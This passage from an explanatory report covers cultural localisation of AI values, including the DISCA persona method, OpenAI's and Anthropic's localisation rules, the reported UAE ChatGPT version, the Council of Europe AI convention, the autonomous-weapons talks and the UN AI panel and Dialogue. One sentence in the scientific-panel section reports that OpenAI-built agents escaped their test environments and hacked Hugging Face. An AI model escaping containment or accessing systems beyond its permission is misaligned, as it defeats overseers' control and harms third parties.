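where s is the size of the correction the model really needs, v is the variance among the personas and N is their number. With four personas and s = 1, the best fraction is 0.8 if v is 1, and 0.5 if v is 4. Nobody knows s in practice, so DISCA only imitates the pattern. The formula also assumes that the personas' errors are independent, which is doubtful because one model plays all four and may have the same misconception about the country each time.

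Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA in 20 countries against other methods that need no training. These are the results for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Average misalignment |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.454 |
| A paragraph describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| The same fixed correction to every answer for a country | 0.439 |
| Direct changes to the model's internal activity | 0.430 |
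| Prompts to answer as six different personas | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

The paragraph made almost no difference, so developers may not be able to localise values with a short instruction. DISCA reduced misalignment on all seven models in the study, by 3% to 24%. Most of the gain came from its simplest parts, the personas' average and the running average. On the two models that allowed a direct comparison, those parts alone did slightly better than the full method.

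Most of DISCA's improvement also did not depend on having the right country's profile. Substituting a random country's profile, or even the most dissimilar one, raised misalignment by at most 0.003 on the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models and by about 0.02 on the larger, compared with total gains of about 0.09 and 0.07. A likely explanation is that DISCA makes models less extreme. People in every country disagree about these dilemmas, so a model that stops giving the same answer every time moves closer to people's answers in all of those countries. The running average probably adds to this effect, since it combines dilemmas about pets, age and numbers of lives in a single figure.

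### The problem of averages

Suppose 55% of people in a country think that adults should obey their parents about whom to marry, and 45% disagree. An assistant that always voices the majority view misrepresents 45% of the country. It could instead voice each view in proportion to its support, or choose between them by tossing a coin.

| What the assistant does | Chance that a random citizen shares the view it voices | Gap between its answers and the country's |
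|---|---|---|
| Always voices the majority view | 55% | 45 points |
| Voices each view in proportion | 50.5% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 5 points |

If a country splits 55% to 45% on a question, an assistant that answers in the same proportions matches the country's distribution of views exactly but agrees with individuals only 50.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). One that always sides with the majority agrees with them 55% of the time. The proportional assistant may also give two sisters opposite advice on the same day. A coin toss agrees with individuals almost as often, at 50%, without using any information about the country. Misalignment scores have the same weakness, and Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs rewards less extreme decisions.

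An assistant that adopted a country's majority view on every question would have a set of opinions that few citizens share, and the more questions it covered, the fewer would agree with it on all of them. If 55% of people hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.55¹⁰, or about one person in 400, holds it on all ten. Real opinions are related, so the true figure would be higher, but still small.

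When a country is divided on a question, a conversational assistant can say so and give the main reasons on each side, or ask what the user thinks. But a self-driving car or a content-moderation program has to act, so somebody must choose a rule for it. A survey can inform that choice, but Dao-Sy and colleagues stress that matching a population's answers does not show that the majority ought to decide.

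Personas can also turn averages into stereotypes. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite earlier research in which a persona's social characteristics changed a model's moral decisions much more than the same characteristics change people's. A model that plays an elderly Vietnamese woman may therefore exaggerate how much her age and nationality affect her moral decisions. In another test, models wrote short passages without being told which country the passages were about. For one model, using personas to choose among drafts raised the number of typically local items from 8 to 47 across 288 prompts. Readers may like these details, but a passage that includes them can still be wrong about what people there believe.

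Models can also understate how much countries differ on moral questions. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that national averages on these questions varied several times more in a worldwide survey than in models' estimates. The models tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current assistants.

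Minorities fare worst under averaging. DISCA's personas differ by age but not by religion, ethnicity or region, so a religious minority that makes up 10% of every age group has about a tenth of the influence on each persona and no persona of its own. Even the four groups that do have personas get limited protection. By the method's own measure, at least one of them lost out in just over half of the dilemmas on the two Qwen2.5 models.

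### OpenAI's rules and the UAE version

OpenAI has published rules on how far it will adapt its models to a country. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) argues that most countries cannot build the best models themselves and want to adapt existing ones. It gives the example of a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

Some limits apply to every use of OpenAI's models, including by governments. The company will not allow its models to be used to assist persecution or mass surveillance, manipulate people, or erode participation in civic life. It makes further promises for its consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may affect language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information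 is missing and why. The same applies to anything ChatGPT adds.

In the alcohol example, ChatGPT could therefore answer in the local dialect and recommend only juice, as long as it mentioned the legal restriction, but it could not claim that French people seldom drink wine with dinner.

The *Model Spec* lets localisation override its binding principles where this "relates to legal compliance", so a strict enough law could still remove one side of an argument, though users would have to be told. It also encourages but does not require businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to follow the promises made to consumers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system instructions, but only in the company's own products.

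On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was preparing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE with the Abu Dhabi AI group G42. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use and would be a further-trained model that spoke the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. People outside the government would still have the global ChatGPT, which would show a notice when Emirati law prohibited an answer.

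A version for the government would probably count as an organisation's product, which puts it outside most of the promises.

| Possible feature | ChatGPT for the public | Version for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati dialect | Allowed | Allowed |
| Omitting illegal content, with a notice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Omitting it without a notice | Prohibited | Discouraged |
| Favouring the monarchy's political line | Prohibited, apart from disclosed changes that a law requires | Discouraged, and prohibited if it amounts to manipulation |
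| Helping to persecute critics | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The reported plan may therefore comply with OpenAI's rules even if the chatbot favours the monarchy. Whether the slant misleads people depends largely on who uses the chatbot. An official who asks for a draft speech expects the government's view, but a citizen who asks a chatbot on a ministry's website about an election may mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one. The claim about the political line comes from a single unnamed person and describes what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to.

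OpenAI does not appear to have announced such a version by early December 2026, but it has expanded its work in the country. On 2 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported that one of them puts government regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit applications. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and each assessment can be traced to a specific rule. Another agreement will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools for five years.

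The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), mentions neither a specially trained ChatGPT nor limits on political content. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped the project, because a government can start using an internal tool without announcing it. OpenAI's models can now also run on computers inside the UAE, but the service described in tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* determines only where the computing happens and does not control the models' political output.

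OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* called the company's programme for governments "rooted in democratic values". The programme's first partner was the UAE, which has hereditary rulers and no political parties. A chatbot that took the monarchy's side would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the programme, even if the detailed rules allowed it.

A company's models do not always follow its written rules. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the *Model Spec* rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders can check the public ChatGPT by asking it the same questions from Abu Dhabi and London and comparing the facts in its answers, but they cannot do this with a version that only officials can use.

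### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic relies more on general rules about its business customers, which it calls operators, than on rules about countries. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what Claude discusses and change many of its defaults. By default, Claude gives balanced information on contested political questions and does not volunteer its own opinions. An operator may ask for one-sided persuasive writing but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests.

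Under the constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why. A user in the alcohol example might learn only that the assistant doesn't discuss drinks. Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT would have to give the legal reason, which is more informative. But Anthropic's rule also applies when another business builds the product, whereas OpenAI only encourages those businesses to explain omissions.

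Both companies prohibit some uses outright. Anthropic's constitution absolutely bans its models from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over a society. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and it acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model that Anthropic trained specially for a government might therefore not be bound by some of the constitution's rules, much as the UAE version might not be bound by some of OpenAI's.

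### Travellers and residents

A localised assistant needs some way to decide which country's version a person gets. Location is the obvious criterion, but it would give a German tourist in Abu Dhabi a version designed for Emirati values. Language is no better, since an Arabic speaker may live in Cairo, Paris or Detroit. Nationality stays the same when people travel, but using it would tie emigrants to the majority opinion of a country they may have left because they disagreed with it.

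The values of a country's citizens can differ widely from those of its residents, as in the UAE, where roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of them from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. A chatbot there would misrepresent most residents if it were adapted to the values of Emirati citizens, and would misrepresent the citizens if it were adapted to the average resident.

It helps to separate law from values. A country's laws bind everyone on its territory, so location is a reasonable basis for a legal notice or a filter. The language of the question is usually the best guide to which language to answer in. But neither location nor language is a good guide to what someone believes about marriage or religion. Dao-Sy and colleagues advise developers never to infer a person's values from nationality, and to use the person's stated preferences where available. This would suit a tourist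 and a member of a minority equally well. Using stated preferences can still be risky where the authorities may demand a company's data, because a record of someone's religious doubts could put them in danger.

### Whether a global default is neutral

Many users will never state any preferences, so the developer still has to choose a default. Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that existing defaults are closest to the views of rich Western populations, so a single worldwide default extends one group's values to everyone else, even though treating every country alike may look fairest. The countries furthest from the default also tend to have the least data and computing power to change it.

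This objection is sound, but it does not follow that governments should choose the default instead. A government may be further from a dissident's values than a foreign company is. The objection also applies less to facts, such as the number of people who died in a massacre, than to customs that vary by country, such as how to address an elderly stranger. A developer could reasonably keep facts the same everywhere, adapt manners and legal notices to each place, and present contested moral questions as contested unless the user asks for a particular view.

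Even that arrangement is not neutral, since an even-handed answer can offend believers, and no default could satisfy both them and their critics. A global default does make mistakes easier to find, because when a researcher in Nairobi discovers a bias, the finding applies to users everywhere. With a hundred national versions, someone would have to test each one, and the versions that governments keep for their own officials would be the hardest to test.

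## Treaties and declarations that leave room for difference

Diplomats can write a treaty that lets each state choose some of its duties. More states will then sign, but the treaty will require less of them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics both took this approach. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments have been trying for more than ten years to find wording they can all accept.

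### Five drafting tools

The simplest way to leave room for difference is to use a broad term. States that disagree about whether a bank must publish its software's code may still agree that it owes customers "appropriate" transparency. Each can sign without changing its law, but violations are then hard to prove.

An optional clause lets a state choose between duties or take on an additional one. For example, about two-thirds of the states that the UN Human Rights Committee monitors have accepted its procedure for individual complaints, and the United States has not. But states can also use the option to do less. Suppose six of ten states would sign a treaty with a strict duty and the other four would refuse. An optional clause brings in all ten, but if two of the six then choose the easier option, only four are bound by the strict duty.

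Reservations give the drafters less control, because each state writes its own exemption. When Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it declared that Islamic law would prevail where the two conflicted. International law does not permit reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose. Several European governments objected to this one, but Saudi Arabia remained a party. Dozens of the convention's 189 parties joined with reservations.

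Drafters can also exempt a whole field, such as defence, for every state. This reassures governments that would never let outsiders examine their armies. But the same face recognition software can be used to find a missing child or follow a protester, so a government may be able to exempt a system by giving it to a different agency.

A framework convention sets out aims and procedures, and leaves specific duties to later protocols that states join separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not restrict any chemicals, but its 1987 Montreal Protocol did, and every UN member eventually joined both. The risk is that states never agree on a protocol.

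### Duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The negotiators came from the organisation's 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina.

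Article 1 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to the convention, so a state whose laws already suffice need not pass new ones. The measures may vary with how severe and how likely the harm is. Articles 4 and 5 require parties to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law when they or others use AI. Articles 6 to 13 set out principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy.

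The principle of equality in Article 10 relies on the definitions of discrimination in international law and each country's own law. The accurate hiring system discussed earlier selects 60% of one group and 40% of another. A state that counts unequal results as possible discrimination would judge this system differently from a state that counts only unequal treatment, but both could comply with Article 10.

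The articles on remedies and risk are more specific. Under Article 14, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision when an AI system could significantly affect their human rights, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 16 requires parties to have AI systems assessed for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses, but it can decide for itself whether to do so.

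### Private companies and national security

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets a state either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create. The state must declare which option it has chosen, and it can change that choice later.

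The clause was a compromise between the EU, which wanted to cover companies, and the United States and some other countries, which wanted to cover mainly the public sector. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU filed its own declaration when it ratified and plans to carry out the convention through the AI Act, which already binds companies. The drafters wrote in their explanatory report that they expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach over time, but there is no deadline for doing so.

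A state that chooses other measures must still address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A bank's lending software therefore isn't exempt. But if the bank rejects someone without giving them enough information to contest the decision, that person may have no claim under Article 14.

Parties to the convention need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

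The convention lets no outside body decide whether a government has invoked national security honestly. If an interior ministry transfers its traveller-screening software to the security service, the other parties could ask questions but could not compel an answer. People in Council of Europe countries could still take a case to the European Court of Human Rights, because the AI convention does not reduce states' existing human rights duties.

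The only reservation the convention permits concerns federal states, whose central governments may lack the power to impose some duties on their regions. Governments that want more freedom must rely on the options and exemptions in Article 3. This makes the parties' duties more predictable than if each party wrote its own exemptions.

### Monitoring and entry into force

A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor the convention. It can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties must also have independent national oversight bodies. The conference cannot hear complaints from individuals or impose fines, so it will depend on governments' willingness to criticise each other.

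Irish Tech News reported that the first ten signatories of the Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention, in September 2024, included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. The total had reached 18 when Bosnia and Herzegovina signed on 9 December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention*. Three more signed in the first half of 2026, including Armenia and Albania.

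Signing a treaty shows support, but only ratification binds a state. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). At the end of June, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no date for the convention to take effect.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council. Its 27 member states have generally left the convention to the EU, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Once these conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last ratification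 needed came on 10 January, it would take effect on 1 May.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has far more support, partly because it is not binding. All 193 states that were then members adopted it in November 2021. The United States and Israel did not take part because they had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

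UNESCO appointed 24 experts in 2020 to draft its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, invited public comments, and had government negotiators revise the text in 2021. Under UNESCO's constitution, a recommendation needs a simple majority, while a convention needs a two-thirds majority and each state must then ratify it. Members must submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done, but they may decide not to implement it.

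These easy terms allowed some surprisingly specific statements. According to the recommendation, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this, although Western critics accuse it of both. It could do so without changing its policies by denying that its programmes fit those descriptions. Another passage states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Russia accepted this qualified wording while opposing any treaty on autonomous weapons.

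UNESCO also helps governments compare their laws and institutions with the recommendation. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, is a long questionnaire about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. When a government asks for an assessment, a national team collects statistics and documents to answer the questions. The team also consults ministries, companies, universities and campaign groups, then writes a report with recommendations. UNESCO does not rank countries, which probably makes governments more willing to admit weaknesses.

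Dozens of governments have begun or finished an assessment. Chile was among the first to finish, and it offers some of the best evidence of an effect. In May 2024 its government published an updated national AI policy that drew on the assessment, and sent an AI bill to Congress. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, an approach found in the EU's AI Act but not in UNESCO's recommendation, so the assessment may have influenced when Chile acted more than which rules it chose.

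Chile had also published its first AI policy in 2021, before the recommendation existed, so it might have updated the policy anyway. The same problem affects most of the evidence, because governments that ask for an assessment are usually already working on AI policy. A better test would compare them with similar countries that did not ask for one.

### The dispute over human control of weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention from 1980. A state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies were widely using them. However, Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that they have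 adopted no new protocol since one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

In 2016, the Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023, the parties asked the group to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. This allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft.

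Their main dispute is about human control. Suppose an officer sends out drones to destroy any tank they find in a certain area over the next two hours. The officer sets these limits, but the drones select the individual tanks. Someone who thinks a person must approve every target would call these drones uncontrolled, while someone who thinks it is enough for a person to set the limits would disagree.

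The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have effects their operators cannot predict or that are meant to target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). At a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia agreed that human control is important but argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form the control takes.

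The group's draft became weaker on human control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in November 2024 the draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* explains that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later moved the phrase from the section on existing law to one on duties specific to these weapons. A state could then support human control as a new duty without conceding that the law already required it.

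The version the group adopted on 4 September 2026 refers instead to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

On the final day of UN talks on AI weapons, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised a Washington Post investigation. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, adds that the two countries removed the requirement for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and a reference to ethics. Each had about ten lawyers in the room, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

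The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained rules similar to some of the deleted ones. This suggests that the United States objected less to the safeguards than to an international text that might bind it. But President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, so American policy on the safeguards may be changing.

The group did make progress on other points. It agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, which the US delegate said it had long been unable to do. The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers intended. In den Bosch explained that it covers a system that chooses its own targets within a category, such as the drones looking for any tank. A particular formation that military personnel have identified themselves does not count as such a category.

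### Consensus and majority votes

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but it cannot oblige states to negotiate or to accept a treaty.

In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's committee on disarmament that stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the same committee to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained. Almost as many states supported this more demanding request, but the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, opposed it.

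The word "instrument" probably helped attract votes, since it covers anything from voluntary guidelines to a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That figure is not strictly comparable with the vote count, because campaigners compiled it and a state had to do more than vote to be included. But some governments evidently support an instrument but are not ready to support a binding one.

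### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what the expert group would do next. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted one by 2027.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed in the conference's last hours.

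| Time | What states would do | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol | |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly clarifies existing law | A clear aim of making new rules |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | A protocol as the result |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding elements |
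| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The expert group will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, presented the result as proof that diplomacy can still work in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). Compared with an outright collapse, the result gives treaty supporters a fixed period to work on a single text, but Russia and the United States can each still prevent that text from becoming binding.

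States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Other governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks had failed to ban either. Both treaties are strict, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined them. Members can also withdraw, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did from the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they felt threatened by Russia. South Africa wants negotiations on autonomous weapons, but in September it warned against moving them out of the CCW, saying that rival forums could deepen divisions between states.

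### Whether vague texts lead to agreement

Supporters of vague texts argue that such wording keeps opponents talking until agreement becomes possible. The ozone treaties are their best example, since a convention with no limits on chemicals led to a protocol with strict ones about two and a half years later. The weapons talks also offer some support for the argument. In 2018, 28 countries wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Now 98 support or would consider a binding text, although such a text need not be a ban. After more than a decade of talks, even the United States and Russia accept a written description of the weapons and some role for human control.

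Critics reply that a vague text can make disagreement look like agreement. Before the expert group adopted its report in September, Turkey's delegate put on record that the phrase "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also opposed basing a treaty on the group's work, whereas Austria accepted the same report and wanted it to become the basis for one. Their agreement on the wording settled very little about what an army may do. Austria also argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues.

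Time helped governments agree on protecting the ozone layer for reasons that mostly do not apply to autonomous weapons. Two months after governments adopted the 1985 convention, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. This new evidence could change governments' minds because it made the danger hard to deny, and chemical companies were able to develop substitutes. A government that opposes limits on autonomous weapons because it expects an advantage from them may become more opposed as the weapons improve. It also benefits from each year of talks without a rule in force, as long as its rivals do not catch up.

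Some ways of drafting a treaty or declaration hide disagreement more than others. The Council of Europe's convention requires states to declare publicly how they will treat private companies. Ukraine's declaration shows companies that the convention's detailed duties may not apply to them there, and it shows Ukrainian campaigners which decision to ask their government to change. But two governments can both accept a phrase such as "control and human judgment" without revealing that they would give opposite orders to the officer with the drones.

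## Global forums and competing organisations

The UN handles civilian AI separately from autonomous weapons. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments can discuss that evidence. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts both bodies to non-military uses of AI and gives neither the power to make rules. By November 2026, China had founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai, France had recruited companies to a voluntary pledge, and the United States had rejected global governance of AI.

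### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General invited applications and proposed a list of members, whom the General Assembly then appointed. IT-Online reported more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

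The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. This is a much wider spread than that of the AI ethics guidelines Jobin and colleagues collected, none of which came from an African country. States had adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote, but when the Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

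The main argument for keeping evidence apart from negotiation is that governments have a reason to dispute the facts behind rules they dislike. The resolution on AI therefore asks its panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes its work in almost the same words, but governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The AI panel needs no such approval under the resolution, so it can publish faster and more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

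The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). It can also publish short briefs at any time. In September it described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

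The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not fully separate from politics. Its preliminary report (2026) starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Both views are reasonable, but they are political judgements, and the United States disagrees with them.

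### The panel on differing values

The panel found that AI systems designed for engagement and scale "are not neutral" and mainly embed the cultural assumptions of English speakers and the global North. Most of its evidence concerns language. Developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia that has 7 to 9 million speakers.

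Better data would correct that mistake without controversy, but it would not determine what an assistant should tell a Tigrinya speaker who asks whether a grown daughter should obey her father. The panel recommends more representative data, investment in neglected languages, and changes in who develops and owns AI. It does not discuss what a developer should do when people from two well-represented cultures want opposite answers.

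This gap follows from the panel's mandate. Scientists can measure how much people's views differ, as the Moral Machine researchers did, but those measurements cannot show whose views should prevail. The panel does have expertise on the subject, since its members include Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher who recommends dialogue between ethical traditions.

The panel reports some evidence on how governments may influence the values in AI systems. It cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries more favourably if their governments controlled the media more tightly. This is a correlation, and the panel says only that media control "might" have this effect, through state media in the models' training data. Such an effect could help explain the Oversight Board's finding that some models are reluctant to criticise restrictive governments. If a model's training data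 about a country came mainly from state newspapers, it would contain little criticism of that country's leaders.

### Statements at the first Dialogue

Most of the world's governments attended the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reported more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported fewer, with more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, including over 60 ministers.

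The governments' statements differed most obviously on human rights. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described Europe's approach as "grounded in international human rights law", with people's dignity, rights and freedoms at its centre. EJIL: Talk! found similar references in the statements of Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries. Türkiye and Japan did not mention them either.

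The three scholars concluded that jurisdictions disagree on whether a global approach based on human rights is needed. The omission of human rights law from some statements is weaker evidence of this than it may seem. Uruguay's delegation delivered both its own statement, which invoked human rights law, and the joint statement of the Group of 77 (2026), which omitted it. A joint statement contains what all the members can accept, or at least what none will block, and this group includes both Uruguay and Iran. Japan, for its part, has ratified the main UN human rights treaties.

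The Group of 77 also endorsed protections including human oversight, safeguards against bias and discrimination, and respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties. The 2025 resolution, which every state let pass, lists the protection of human rights among the Dialogue's topics. The disagreement is therefore more about whether rights should be the basis for everything else than about whether they matter. The Group of 77 considers AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and wants governments' sovereignty and "policy space" to be fully respected.

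The two statements also used a familiar UN phrase differently. The EU wanted AI to benefit humanity while "leaving no one behind", but the Group of 77 wanted it to leave "no country behind". A government could meet the second aim by acquiring data centres and trained engineers, even if it used them to watch its critics. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* reported that the coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights online, had warned about AI-assisted surveillance and censorship.

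The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary concluded that everyone must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children. Child protection may have come up so often because governments of all kinds can support it. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so it does not show that the Group of 77 had accepted the EU's approach.

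### Access to the technology

Almost everyone at the Dialogue wanted wider access to AI. According to figures cited by the panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could become dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data.

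EJIL: Talk! considers access the theme most likely to produce commitments. A government can support access without giving up any of its views on religion, speech or the family, but the cost is an obstacle. The Group of 77 asked for technology transfer, permanent training programmes and new ways to raise money, but the financing would be voluntary. The European Union supported "widely accessible" AI and offered to share its experience of regulation, without promising money or computing power.

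Access also doesn't remove the conflict over values, because a model keeps its developer's default behaviour even when a country receives it cheaply. The Group of 77 recognised this and asked for the capacity to develop AI, govern it and "adapt it to national contexts". A health ministry could use that capacity to correct dangerous translations, but an interior ministry could also use it to train a chatbot to praise the president.

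Governments called this control over AI "sovereignty", but they meant different things by the word. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. This definition suits China, which sells AI products that the United States discourages other countries from buying. India's foreign minister later defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The EU's delegate used "sovereign" to describe an AI industry with more computing capacity in Europe. A country that freely chose to buy all its AI from China would be sovereign in the Chinese sense but not in the other two.

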